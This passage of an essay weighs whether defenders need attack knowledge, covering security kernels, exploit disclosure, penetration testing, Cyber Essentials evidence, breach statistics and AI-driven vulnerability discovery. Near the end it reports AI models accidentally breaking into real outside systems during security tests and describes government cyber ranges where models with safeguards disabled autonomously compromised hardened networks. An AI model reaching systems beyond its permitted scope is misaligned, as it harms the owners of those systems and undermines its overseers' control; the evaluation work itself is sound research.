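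Schell's alternative was the security kernel, a small set of programs, perhaps ten or twenty, together with the hardware they control. Every other program has to go through the kernel to read or change information, and the kernel checks each request against the user's clearance and the classification of the data. The designers begin with a mathematical model of these rules and prove that no program can break them. An evaluator then only has to check that the kernel follows the model. Schell called the design "penetration-proof", even against clever attacks its designers had never contemplated.

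If Schell was right, engineers can build a secure machine without a catalog of attacks, which challenges the principle more radically than anything in Ranum's essay. But the guarantee holds only if the kernel is implemented correctly, and it covers only the rules in the security model. The kernel cannot distinguish a colonel from an intruder who logs in with the colonel's stolen password. When Schell wrote, the Air Force had also just ended the kernel's development program, with about four years and $10 million of work left before a full prototype.

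In the meantime, people had to use existing systems. *A Penetration Analysis of the Michigan Terminal System*, by Hebbard, Fishman and colleagues, describes how they broke into a major operating system. The paper stresses how much such a project teaches, and defends penetration testing as a cost-effective tool to use until new designs such as the kernel were ready. Most commercial software never really moved to those designs.

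Anderson and Schell also learned more from attackers than their conclusion suggests. Anderson blamed the weakness of existing systems on designers who had dismissed deliberate attack as unrealistic and planned only for accidents. The break-ins were the best evidence that those designers were wrong. Studying attacks therefore showed that the machines needed a new kind of design, but it did not provide that design or any proof that the design worked.

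### Does skill at attacking go stale?

Ranum's remaining argument is that learning to build systems that resist attack is more sensible than learning to recognize bad ones. An exploit stops working once everyone has patched the hole it uses, so a person who studies exploits has to keep learning new ones or fall behind, whereas skill in design stays useful.

Ranum assumes that people can learn to build well without learning to break things. Isaac Dawson (2005) challenged that assumption on Dailydave, asking how he could design a secure system if he could not identify an insecure one. He had learned to find flaws by reading other people's exploits, and new ones still taught him things. Cruz thought that Ranum had confused two skills. He agreed that running somebody else's attack program has limited value, but said that finding a flaw and writing an exploit for it gives a full understanding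 of how a system is built. He thought this skill was becoming a requirement for anyone who audits applications. Miessler similarly argued that a student who learns how a computer arranges its memory is learning engineering. Errata Security still met programmers who did not believe that attackers could exploit certain memory errors, and it responded by demonstrating that they could.

These testimonies come from people who enjoy attacking things and are good at it, so they should not count for too much. Ranum himself gave a stronger reason to doubt the premise. In *The Network Police Blotter* (2000), his column in ;login:, the magazine of the computing association USENIX, he complained that a huge number of current exploits used buffer overruns, in which a program writes more data into a space than the space can hold. The Morris worm had used the same kind of error to spread across the internet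 in 1988. An explanation of how overruns work was therefore as useful in 2000 as it had been in 1988, even though any single exploit from 1988 was useless by then.

Details of specific exploits go out of date quickly, but descriptions of attack techniques can stay current for decades. Ranum therefore has a good argument against making defenders memorize this year's exploits, but it doesn't apply to teaching programmers how whole classes of attack work. Experiments on teaching are needed to determine whether programmers learn this better by carrying out attacks themselves.

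Ranum also predicted that the idea that hacking is cool would be dead within ten years. The hacking classes are still running.

### Should researchers publish exploits?

Ranum's objection to hacking was moral as well as practical, and he had made the moral case earlier. Around 2000, many researchers practiced "full disclosure", which meant announcing a flaw publicly with all its details, often with a program that exploited it. In his ;login: column, Ranum answered five arguments for this practice.

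| Argument for publishing | Ranum's answer |
|---|---|
| Everyone learns to avoid similar flaws. | Most of the flaws belong to types that programmers already know about. |
| The software maker has to issue a patch. | Makers who care will issue one anyway, and public humiliation barely affects the others. |
| Users have to install the patch. | Most do not. One study found documented holes at more than 60 percent of the internet sites it examined. |
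| Criminals may already know about the flaw. | Only a few do, until publication tells the rest. |
| Defenders need the exploit to test their systems. | They can nearly always check for a flaw without exploiting it. |

Ranum argued that publishing exploits harms ordinary users. Unskilled attackers, or "script kiddies", download the programs and run them against strangers, sometimes without understanding how they work. He asked anyone who found a flaw to work quietly with the maker to fix it. If researchers had to publish an exploit, he said, they could at least warn users two or three weeks ahead. He also wanted makers who knowingly sold dangerous products to be held responsible for the damage.

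Ranum is less convincing about testing. Checking the version number shows whether a company has installed a patch, but not whether its other safeguards would stop the attack, or how often. CIS's coverage figures don't include that rate either. The popular scanning program nmap has functions for hiding a scan, and Ranum asked why an honest professional would ever need to hide an authorized one. One good reason is to find out whether the defenders notice. Alan Paller wanted federal auditors to send harmless imitation attacks for much the same purpose.

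The quarrel resumed on Dailydave in 2005. Ranum (2005) argued that hacking does society more harm than good. When another subscriber compared security research to biology, Ranum replied that a doctor can spend a lifetime fighting viruses without creating a killer virus. He accused his colleagues of "educating the enemy and making money doing so". Haroon Meer (2005), a South African penetration tester, could not see how hacking differed from picking locks, which a page on Ranum's own website called cool. Aitel (2005), in *Exactly 500 word essay on "Why hacking is cool*", defended hackers as a check on governments and companies that watch the public, a political argument that does not address Ranum's engineering argument.

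Cruz feared that Ranum was close to calling for censorship, and he asked what state software would be in if nobody outside the companies that make it had looked for flaws. But he admitted that researchers have a conflict of interest, because better software would leave them with less to find. As a compromise, he proposed making companies disclose how many flaws they know of in their products, without the technical details.

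### What the success of outside research refutes

Ranum lost the wider argument about outsiders. Leading academic security conferences now routinely publish attacks on real systems, and large software makers expect outsiders to report flaws to them. But he got part of what he asked for, since many researchers now tell the maker first and publish only after a patch is ready.

A profession can adopt a habit because it is profitable, so the popularity of vulnerability research is weak evidence that it works. Even if it does work, that weakens some parts of Ranum's case more than others. It most weakens his claim that attack skill goes stale, because researchers could hardly build on earlier work if every patch made their knowledge obsolete. It also undermines his conclusion that penetrate and patch is pointless, since fixing a flaw before criminals use it helps the users of a bad design, though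 the design remains bad, as he says. His argument about lists is unaffected because it does not depend on who looks for flaws or what they publish. A company could pay for outside reports and still let every computer in the building run any program its user clicks on.

### Criticism from inside the profession

Richard Bejtlich, who had complained that the Consensus Audit Guidelines did not tell an organization how it was faring against real intruders, also had doubts about the slogan. In *Offense and Defense Inform Each Other*, a 2009 post on his blog TaoSecurity, he observed that people who talked about the guidelines took "offense informing defense" to mean that a company should ask its red team how to break in. He thought this was a great idea, but not a new one, and only a step beyond listing vulnerabilities. SANS and the FBI had published a Top Twenty list of dangerous flaws years earlier,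 with much the same purpose and the same appeal to pooled expertise.

Bejtlich saw a gap in this reading. A red team is supposed to imitate the adversary, which requires studying the adversary. He wrote that a good red team breaks in with methods it knows, while a great one uses methods the adversary knows. Defenders learn those methods by detecting and investigating real intrusions, so defense also has to inform offense, which he called "just as critical". His criticism fits the popular reading of the slogan better than the original one, since CSIS had meant attacks that had actually compromised systems. It also assumes, as he says himself, an organization with mature offensive and defensive teams, and a company with one overworked administrator has neither.

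Meer defended hacking against Ranum in 2005, but he later judged his own trade more harshly. In 2011 he gave a talk at the 44CON conference in London, and his company, Thinkst, published the annotated slides as *Penetration Testing considered Harmful Today* (2012). Testers were supposed to imitate attackers, he said, "but these days we just emulate other pen testers."

Meer's main evidence was an informal poll about zero-days, which are flaws that have no patch because the software's maker does not yet know about them. He asked experienced friends how many good zero-day exploits they would need to get from the internet to a typical client's most valuable data. He had guessed three, but almost everyone said one, even though the clients had paid for penetration tests for years. Meer put the price of such an exploit at about $5,000 to $10,000, which many criminals could afford. Testers who had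 no such exploits liked to say that they always got in anyway. He replied that clients need to know how anyone might break in, and that one tester's success shows only how that tester got in. One team will get in with a zero-day, another with a reused password and another with a deceptive email, and each will write a satisfactory report that misses the other two routes. Reports seldom mentioned browsers, though he considered them the weakest programs on most machines.

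Meer also tried to explain why the service sold so well despite helping so little. Buyers cannot tell good testers from bad ones, so they offer an average price, and the good testers gradually leave the market. Economists call this a market for lemons, after the slang term for defective used cars. The industry also keeps refining a method that may have been the wrong one from the start. If so, refinement can improve results only up to a point, and switching to a better method would make them worse at first.

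His remedy makes testing both more realistic and less dependent on exploits. The client and the tester first agree on who the likely opponent is and how many zero-days that opponent could buy. The tester then gets that many cards, perhaps five, and can play one to be given control of a chosen machine without attacking it. The test continues from there, so it can still turn up surprises such as a forgotten computer that stores everyone's passwords. Nobody has to write an exploit, because the tester only needs to know what it would cost and what access it would give.

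The testing company SensePost replied in *Pentesting in the spotlight* (2012). It compared a penetration test to a cholesterol test, which does not cure heart attacks but helps a patient decide what to change. SensePost liked the cards and suggested adding others, such as a dishonest administrator or a supplier that attackers have broken into. It preferred to begin with threat modeling, in which the client and the tester model the whole system, list everything that could go wrong, rank the risks and test the most important ones. SensePost had an interest in defending its product, but the comparison is sound, and Meer had conceded that a test suits a company that has already done much to protect itself and wants a yes-or-no answer. Even so, his *What Got Us Here Wont Get Us There* (2015) still listed penetration testing among the profession's bad habits.

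### Which claim each critic denies

Ranum denies the every-defender claim outright. He wrote in 2000 that "no legitimate security professional needs to act like a hacker", and in his essay he tells defenders to spend their time on design. He also denies the ranking claim, at least as a method, because default deny lets an owner choose protections by asking what the system is for. Even so, he cites worms, break-ins and the behavior of script kiddies whenever he explains why default deny is worth the trouble.

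Anderson and Schell deny the ranking claim for the part of a computer that enforces access rules. Designers use the model to decide what to build there, and no list of known attacks could be complete enough to replace it. Schell also sees little value in the every-defender claim. He wanted commanders to get a clear answer to one question: whether their security depended on the computer's internal controls. They could ask that without knowing how to break into a computer.

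Bejtlich accepts the ranking claim but wants it to be based on better knowledge. He asks red teams, who are specialists, to study real intruders, which is far less than asking every defender to learn how to attack. Meer also accepts the claim, since his version of a test begins with knowing the opponent and the opponent's budget. But he denies that the penetration tests companies were buying gave them that knowledge.

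## How much protection does basic hygiene give?

The critics' case is easiest to accept as the modest claim that routine hygiene stops most break-ins, so most defenders can manage without exploit detail. The percentages from CIS's Community Defense Model can't show whether this is true, because they count attack techniques instead of break-ins. A proper test would assign hygiene measures to randomly chosen organizations and compare their losses with those of the rest. Governments and insurers mostly rely on weaker evidence, from comparisons between organizations that chose to adopt protective measures and organizations that did not.

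### Cyber Essentials

Cyber Essentials, a certification scheme for basic hygiene that the British government launched in 2014, covers firewalls, secure configuration, software updates, user accounts and protection against malware. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) describes two levels. For the basic certificate, an organization assesses itself and a certifier verifies the answers. For Cyber Essentials Plus, independent testers also check a sample of its systems. Neither level requires anyone on the organization's staff to have seen an exploit.

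On its *Cyber Essentials scheme* page, the government claims that the scheme helps protect against "almost all cyber threats". A 2019 study by Such and colleagues gives this some support, according to *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?*, a review of research on protective measures by Woods and Seymour (2024). Such and colleagues invented four companies and drew 200 vulnerabilities at random from a list of ten thousand real ones. Of the 200, 137 could have affected the companies, and the scheme's controls dealt fully or partly with 98.5 percent of those. Woods and Seymour expect the real figure to be well below that. Such and colleagues assumed that companies install patches promptly, which many do not. They also chose vulnerabilities at random, whereas attackers prefer the ones that give them the most access for the least effort.

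*Assessing Effectiveness of Cyber Essentials Technical Controls* (2024) uses detailed accounts of real incidents, including ransomware attacks, to assess which controls would have prevented them. The scheme's controls worked well against intruders who try to operate a victim's machines remotely. They did little to address human mistakes, which were a major factor in the ransomware cases. The researchers recommended adding logging and monitoring.

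Neither study compares certified organizations with uncertified ones, but insurers can. In *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, a speech for the scheme's tenth anniversary, Feryal Clark, the cybersecurity minister at the time, announced their finding that certified organizations were 92 percent less likely to make an insurance claim. She said the government had always believed that the scheme worked and could now prove it.

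The government published an independent evaluation on the same day, Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024). According to CyberSmart's *Key takeaways from the Cyber Essentials impact evaluation report* (2024), a summary by a company that sells security services, the evaluation cites a different figure, 80 percent fewer claims, from an official review of 2023. An 80 percent reduction leaves 20 of every 100 claims, two and a half times as many as the 8 left by a 92 percent reduction. CyberSmart also reports that 80 percent of the people surveyed agreed that certification can reduce the cost of a common, unsophisticated attack, but this is the opinion of people who had already paid for the certificate.

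### What a useless certificate could achieve

Firms that adopt a control differ from other firms in many ways, and some of those differences affect how often they suffer a break-in. Statisticians call this confounding. Certified firms are unusual, since just over 31,000 of more than 5 million eligible organizations, or about 0.6 percent, held a certificate in early 2024, according to The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics*.

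Confounding can make a certificate that has no effect look highly protective, as an invented example shows. Suppose careful firms make an insurance claim in 1 percent of years and careless firms in 10 percent, whether or not they are certified. Careful firms are more likely to get certified, so they make up 95 percent of the certified group but only 40 percent of the rest.

| Group | Careful firms | Careless firms | Claims per 100 firms a year |
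|---|---|---|---|
| Certified | 95% | 5% | 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 10 = 1.45 |
| Not certified | 40% | 60% | 0.40 × 1 + 0.60 × 10 = 6.4 |

The certified firms make 77 percent fewer claims, and the certificate did nothing. A minister could report this figure in good faith.

In the example, though, confounding can produce a gap of at most 90 percent, because careless firms claim ten times as often as careful ones. For a useless certificate to show 92 percent fewer claims, hidden differences between firms would have to change the risk by a factor of at least 12.5, which carefulness alone seems unlikely to do. But firms also differ in size, and one reinsurance broker in Woods and Seymour's review found that revenue was the most important predictor of claims. CyberSmart points out that many certifiers also include insurance with the certificate, often free. A small firm that received a policy without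 asking for one may be less likely to claim than a larger firm that bought one because it was worried. Unless the insurers compared firms of similar size with similar policies, the 92 percent includes these differences as well as the effect of the controls.

The scheme probably reduces break-ins, because its measures obstruct attacks in ways that engineers understand well. The size of the reduction is still unknown.

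### Which measures do the most?

Woods and Seymour looked for studies of how protective measures related to harm in real organizations facing real attackers. They found eighteen, eleven from industry and seven from universities, and extracted 128 statistical results. Because the studies measured different things in different ways, Woods and Seymour didn't average the results and instead looked for measures that repeatedly ranked near the top. Both authors were affiliated with the insurer Coalition, whose claims data are among the eighteen studies.

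The best predictor of trouble was the attack surface, meaning the parts of an organization's systems that an attacker could reach. The insurance broker Marsh found that organizations that "hardened" their systems, for example by switching off functions they did not need, were 5.58 times less likely to make a claim. The figure for the next best measure it tested was 2.92. Researchers who followed the networks of Fortune 500 companies over time found that the number of open ports, the numbered channels through which a computer accepts connections, predicted several signs of compromise.

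Patching speed came second. Coalition found that customers with one unfixed critical vulnerability were 33 percent more likely to file a claim, and those running software that its maker no longer patched were 3.69 times more likely.

Neither measure requires an administrator to understand exploits. The first is close to Ranum's default deny, since an administrator doesn't need a list of attacks to close every port the business doesn't use.

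However, the review also contains strong signs of confounding. In a study of web hosting companies, the number of internet addresses and domains a company managed explained 71 percent of the variation in abuse. Dozens of security indicators explained only another 3 percent. Another study found that 69 percent of ransomware victims with multi-factor authentication (MFA), a second login step, paid the ransom, compared with 81 percent of victims without it. MFA doesn't restore encrypted files, and Woods and Seymour suggest that organizations with MFA tend to be better run in general and so recover more easily.

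### From one account to a whole company

When vendors say that MFA alone stops 99 percent of attacks, the figure comes from Microsoft, whose researchers studied accounts on the company's own login service and concluded that MFA cut the risk of compromise by that much. Google's figures are lower. A second login step tied to the user's device stopped 94 percent of attacks that began with phishing, in which an attacker tricks someone into giving up a password, and 76 percent of targeted attacks. But when Marsh compared eleven measures across whole organizations, MFA was associated with the smallest reduction in insurance claims.

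These results can all be right, because an intruder usually needs only one account. Suppose a company has 1,000 accounts, each with an independent 1 percent chance of being compromised in a year without MFA. The company is then almost certain to lose at least one. If MFA cuts the risk to 0.01 percent on every account, the chance of losing at least one is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10 percent. But if the company overlooks 50 old accounts when it turns on MFA, the chance is 1 − (0.99⁵⁰ × 0.9999⁹⁵⁰), or about 45 percent. MFA has then only roughly halved the company's risk, even though it cuts the risk to each protected account by 99 percent.

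Woods and Seymour offer this kind of patchy adoption as one explanation. Another is that Marsh's clients are large and may face attackers with the resources to get around MFA. They also warn that Marsh tested each measure separately, which makes spurious results more likely. The same warning applies to the impressive figure for hardening.

They conclude that how an organization implements a control matters more than whether it can say it has one, and that laws requiring particular controls are unlikely to reduce risk. The second conclusion goes further than the evidence. A requirement may well lead to sloppy adoption, but protecting 950 accounts out of 1,000 is still better than protecting none.

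### How intruders get in

Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026) covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches in 145 countries, from roughly the year ending in autumn 2025. Intruders first got in by exploiting a vulnerability in 31 percent of breaches, by phishing in 16 percent and by abusing login credentials in 13 percent. Credential abuse, previously the most common way in, still matters after entry. The Center for Internet Security's *Cybersecurity Hygiene Reinforced by the 2026 Verizon DBIR* reports that 39 percent of breaches involved it at some stage.

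Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) attributes the rise of exploits to slow patching of known vulnerabilities, and notes that the data predate the boom in AI-assisted vulnerability research. The rise therefore supports the case for studying exploits less than it first seems to. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a public catalog of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited. Organizations fully repaired only 26 percent of these in 2025, down from 38 percent the year before, and the median time to a full repair rose from 32 days to 43.

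The typical organization also had 50 percent more of these vulnerabilities to repair. An organization with 100 in the first year would have repaired about 38, and with 150 in the second year it would have repaired 26 percent, or 39. This comparison is rough because it combines a median with an overall share, but organizations seem to have patched about as many vulnerabilities as before.

This is good evidence against the every-defender claim, at least for the people who do the patching. They had a free list of the most urgent work, but they were short of time, working test systems, or permission to interrupt the business, and a course on writing exploits would not have given them any of these.

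The breach data is weaker evidence that hygiene would have protected the victims. Some of the exploited vulnerabilities were zero-days, for which no patch existed. The data also leaves out everyone who was never breached. The low share of breaches attributed to stolen credentials may mean that multi-factor authentication works, or only that exploits have become the easier way in.

### Which vulnerabilities do attackers use?

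Patching does depend on attack knowledge in one respect, because attackers exploit only a small share of vulnerabilities. The security firm VulnCheck put that share near 1.4 percent in 2026, as Clubic reported in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). Woods and Seymour cite an older estimate that around 5 percent are ever exploited. New vulnerabilities have had less time to attract attackers, which may explain some of the difference. Both figures leave out undetected attacks.

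Suppose a company has 1,000 unpatched vulnerabilities and can repair 100 this month, and attackers will try 14 of them, in line with VulnCheck's share. If staff choose at random, they will repair one or two of the 14 on average. With an accurate list of what attackers will try, they could repair all 14, about ten times as many, and still have time for 86 others.

So somebody has to know which vulnerabilities attackers use, which supports the ranking claim. The staff need only the names on the list, which is knowledge at the level of attack statistics. But to produce the list, an investigator has to recognize the traces of a particular exploit on a victim's machine, and usually needs to know how that exploit behaves. As with the CIS Controls, a few specialists work with the detail and everyone else uses their conclusions. Woods and Seymour count CISA's catalog among successful government policies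 because it makes patching more efficient.

The catalog lists a vulnerability only after attackers have used it on someone, which is an obvious weakness. That was tolerable when most organizations had weeks before an attacker reached them.

### More vulnerabilities than anyone can repair

Clubic reported that the number of vulnerabilities recorded in 2026 had passed 100,000 by mid-November, more than twice the total for 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. Richard Horne, head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said at the launch of the agency's annual report that, as a result, large companies were fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update and Linux kernel developers had patched more than a thousand in a month (Martin, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, 2026).

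Progress in repairing vulnerabilities has lagged behind progress in finding them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) covers VulnCheck's critical review of a public ledger in which the AI company Anthropic records vulnerabilities that its models have found. VulnCheck counted 217 marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers. Only about 4 percent of the total had a fix, so even a diligent administrator may have nothing to install for the rest.

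In early November, the NCSC's experts had still not seen exploitation rise as much as discoveries. The stable share that VulnCheck found seems more worrying, because 1.4 percent of twice as many vulnerabilities is twice as many exploited ones. Both can be true, since attackers could spread a similar number of attacks over more vulnerabilities.

Three weeks later the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. But none of the weaknesses involved were new, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*. Attackers were using software designed for red teams, and AI made their attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. The NCSC believes that established practices still work, but that organizations that neglect the basics have less room for error. Verizon had seen a similar pattern a year earlier, when less than 2.5 percent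 of the AI-assisted malware it observed used uncommon techniques.

In the summer of 2026, AI models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta also accidentally broke into real outside systems during security tests, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). Better hygiene would probably have stopped several of these break-ins.

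The Center for Internet Security (CIS) has therefore not changed its advice much. It still calls fundamental practices the most effective defense. It recommends that organizations protect themselves against exploits by keeping an inventory of their software and managing vulnerabilities continuously. CIS sells services based on these practices, but its advice is consistent with what the NCSC had seen attackers do by November.

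### Testing hardened networks against AI

Simulated networks give some idea of what happens when an organization has basic hygiene in place and a capable attacker keeps trying, which real break-ins don't show. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has built several, which it calls cyber ranges. An AI model gets a starting point and a goal and has to work through the network without human help. Three of the ranges differ in how well AISI defended them.

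The first, "The Last Ones", simulates a small company with weak defenses. The attack has 32 steps and would take human experts about 20 hours, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI. A later version of the same model succeeded in 6 of 10.

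"Doing Life" is a similar network with some basic defenses. AISI put antivirus software on every machine, disabled outdated protocols and required machines to sign their traffic to prevent tampering. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 includes AISI's results from July. Opus 5 finished "The Last Ones" in 8 of 10 attempts, but neither it nor any other model had finished "Doing Life" by then.

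This is the cleanest of the three comparisons because the same model attacked two similar networks. With a few routine defenses in place, Opus 5 went from succeeding often to failing every time, though its best attempt completed 22 of the 23 steps. The defenses slowed the model and made it less consistent, but a real intruder who got that far could already have done serious damage.

"Zero Energy" is much harder. AISI spent five months on it, with help from the American security company SpecterOps, and the NCSC helped review the design. The range represents a company that does sensitive commercial research. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists separate account systems for the corporate, management and research parts of the network, a dedicated computer for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic and protective software on the machines. Unlike the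 earlier ranges, it has no attack route planted by AISI.

Two OpenAI models broke in anyway. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Twelve successes in 12 runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as 78 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level, but even at that rate most attacks would succeed.

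| Range | Defenses | Planted route | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Weak | Yes | Claude Opus 5: 8 of 10 attempts |
| Doing Life | Basic hardening | Yes | Claude Opus 5: no complete success, best attempt 22 of 23 steps |
| Zero Energy | Strong hardening | No | GPT-6.2 Astra: 12 of 12 runs; GPT-6 Astra: 11 of 11 completed runs; GPT-5.6 Sol: none |

Different models attacked the last two networks in the table, so it doesn't show that strong hardening works worse than basic hardening. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time against defenses that its successors always got past. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) treats this result as a sign of how quickly the models have advanced since April.

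The models also had several advantages. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally make them refuse such work. A mistake in the network's setup let them reach protected internal services without first breaking into the machines that faced the outside. The security software ran automatically, but no security team or AI defender was there to investigate alarms and remove the intruder. One Windows protection for stored credentials was off for technical reasons. The patches dated from before September, although AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. That delay is fairly realistic, given Verizon's median of 43 days for a repair. The network was also small, with no cloud services and no real users. However, AISI noted that larger budgets or a human guide could make the models more effective still.

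The experiment's most important limitation is that it had no defenders. The median successful run lasted 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra. A team that noticed something odd within the first few hours could have cut the attack short, but the experiment can't show how often a team would notice. Researchers found the same lack of detection in Cyber Essentials and recommended logging and monitoring.

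"Zero Energy" also does not test hygiene against exploit knowledge. The people who hardened the network came from SpecterOps, which specializes in imitating attackers, so they knew far more about attacks than an ordinary administrator does, but the models still got in. The range had no second network, hardened by a team with more exploit detail, for comparison.

The cost of the attacks may matter more than their success rate in determining how much protection hygiene gives. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run cost $168. Hygiene has always worked best against criminals who give up quickly, and most did because persisting cost too much. If an AI model can analyze one network for 15 hours at that price, ordinary companies may start to face the persistence that attackers used to reserve for valuable targets.

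NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), published on the same day as the test results, argues that such models change every organization's risk calculation. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the agency wants organizations to expose less to the internet and to patch within hours. fromIT's *An AI model hacked a hardened test network* observes that none of the advice is new and that the NCSC mainly wants it followed faster. Exposing less makes sense even against an attacker who invents methods along the way, because the attacker still has to reach a machine before trying anything on it. Faster patching helps only with vulnerabilities that someone has already found, reported and fixed.

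## Does learning to attack make people better defenders?

People can install urgent patches from a list without knowing much about attacks. But organizations also need people who can look at a computer and notice that something is wrong, and the SANS Institute's courses are based on the claim that these people should learn to attack. Instructors and their former students mostly give enthusiastic accounts of this training, but few researchers have tested the claim directly.

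### Two courses for future administrators

The most direct test came from two German computer scientists who taught attack techniques and thought it worked well. In *Is Attack Better Than Defense?*, Mink and Freiling (2006) claimed that teaching attack techniques produces better security professionals than teaching defense alone, and proposed an experiment to test this. Mink ran the experiment at RWTH Aachen University in March 2007 and described it in his doctoral thesis comparing the two approaches, *Vergleich von Lehransätzen für die Ausbildung in IT-Sicherheit* (2009).

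More than 100 students applied for 48 places. Mink sorted those he accepted by their score on a written test, then divided them at random between an attack course and a defense course. About 40 took part. He did not tell them that they were in an experiment or that there were two kinds of course. Random assignment makes confounding much less of a problem here than in the Cyber Essentials figures.

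Each course lasted three days. The students heard the same half-hour lectures, which covered both attacks and protective measures, and then did partly different exercises.

| Topic | Extra exercises in the attack course | Extra exercises in the defense course |
|---|---|---|
| Unix systems | Advanced password cracking, removing an intruder's traces | Password rules and expiry dates, looking for an intruder's traces |
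| Software | Exploiting memory and timing errors | Finding and correcting errors in source code |
| Networks | Intercepting passwords, forging addresses | Detecting interception, setting up secure remote login, encrypting email |
| Malware | Installing a Trojan horse and an advanced rootkit, which hides an intruder's presence | Checking system files for changes, searching for rootkits |

The defense students also practiced some attacks, so Mink's experiment compares more attack practice with less. Both groups cracked passwords, tried out a buffer overrun and installed a simpler rootkit, and they did the same exercises on firewalls and web applications. Mink had trouble separating the two approaches because administrators use many of the attackers' tools to check their own systems.

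In the final test, each student played an administrator who had just taken charge of a company's computer. Mink had planted twelve problems on it, including weak passwords, an extra account with full privileges, unnecessary network services and a program that intercepted traffic. Three configuration tasks brought the maximum score to 15 points.

| Knowledge before the course | Attack course, average points | Defense course, average points |
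|---|---|---|
| Little | 5.41 | 5.45 |
| Much | 6.82 | 5.96 |
| All students | 6.11 | 5.70 |

The attack students scored 0.41 points higher on average. If the courses were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in about 53 of every 100 such experiments (p = 0.529). The attack course seems to have helped only the students who already knew a lot, but that pattern could easily be due to chance too (p = 0.489).

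However, the experiment was too small to show that the courses were equally good. Given Mink's margins of error, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.9 points in favor of the defense course to about 1.7 points in favor of the attack course. He would have needed roughly 400 students in each course to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true advantage of 0.41 points. His data also did not establish that students with more prior knowledge did better on the test (p = 0.145), though hardly anyone would doubt that they do.

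The written test gives the attack course more support. Students answered the same 19 questions before and after their course, and the average score rose by 44 percent in the attack group and 28 percent in the defense group. Mink did not test this difference for statistical significance. A rough calculation from his margins of error suggests that chance would produce a gap as large as the one in the final written scores only about 3 times in 100.

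But the defense course ran a week earlier, and its computers crashed and ran out of disk space, so lectures started late, exercises were shorter and the instructors sometimes had no time to go over the answers. By the attack course the following week, they had learned to avoid most of these problems and lectured more confidently. A better-run course would probably raise scores on a written test whatever its exercises were about. The instructors also knew the hypothesis. Mink thought that using three of them, each teaching the same topics in both courses, probably ruled out bias, but it would not do so if all three expected the attack students to do better.

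The courses may have affected what the students looked for. Defense students tended to check for weak passwords and unnecessary network services earlier, while attack students more often began by looking for rootkits and were more likely to find the program intercepting traffic. Mink took this as a sign that the attack students understood real threats better. That reading is reasonable for a machine that someone may already have broken into, but in routine work the defense students' habits seem at least as useful, because exposed services strongly predicted trouble in the insurance data.

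Attack practice also seems to have made students more worried. Afterward, 36 percent of the attack group considered their own computers insecure, compared with 14 percent of the defense group. Mink put little weight on this because worry does not reliably change behavior. Before the courses, 85 percent of all the students said protecting their own systems was important, but only about 30 percent encrypted their data, installed updates regularly or made backups. The students' main shortcoming was poor security hygiene, which they could correct without learning attack techniques such as installing a rootkit.

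Mink repeated the experiment in 2008 with a clearer separation between the courses, but changed so much that he could not combine the results with those from 2007. Mink and Greifeneder (2010), in *Evaluation of the Offensive Approach in Information Security Education*, report "a tendency in favor of the offensive approach". *Why an Offensive Approach to Security Training Is Effective*, a blog post by Security Journey, which sells such training, is less cautious and cites the 2010 paper as a study that "shows this is the case". Ten years after Mink finished his thesis, staff of the US Military Academy overlooked this work and wrote in *Why You Should Start with the Offense* (2019) that no earlier research had evaluated the difference between offensive and defensive teaching.

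Both of Mink's groups heard the same lectures, so they received much the same technique descriptions and differed mainly in how much they worked with exploit detail. The experiment is therefore evidence on whether handling exploits further helps students who have already learned how attacks work, and it showed no clear benefit on the practical task. It cannot show whether the descriptions themselves helped, because both groups received them.

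### Programmers who build and break

Programmers have a different job from administrators, because they have to write code without vulnerabilities. A class at New York University offers some evidence on whether people who are good at this are also good at attacking.

In the fall of 2013, 75 students each wrote a monitor, a small program that decides whether a user may read, overwrite or add to a file. They then received copies of everyone's monitors and wrote programs to get past them. Hooshangi, Weiss and Cappos, in *Can the Security Mindset Make Students Better Testers?*, ran 325 valid attack programs against 61 working monitors, for a total of 19,825 trials. They scored each student's attacks by the share of monitors defeated, and each monitor by the share of attacking students who failed to defeat it.

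Students who wrote good monitors also tended to write good attacks, but many good attackers wrote poor monitors. Although correlation is symmetric, this can happen when more students are good at attacking than at defending. Suppose a class has 60 students, of whom 15 are good at both tasks, 1 only at defending, 25 only at attacking and 19 at neither. Then 15 of the 16 good defenders (94 percent) are also good attackers, but only 15 of the 40 good attackers (38 percent) are also good defenders.

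This is what one would expect if attacking were simply easier. An attacker had to find one mistake in code they could read, while a defender had to avoid every mistake that 68 attackers might look for. Even the least successful attacker defeated 23 percent of the monitors.

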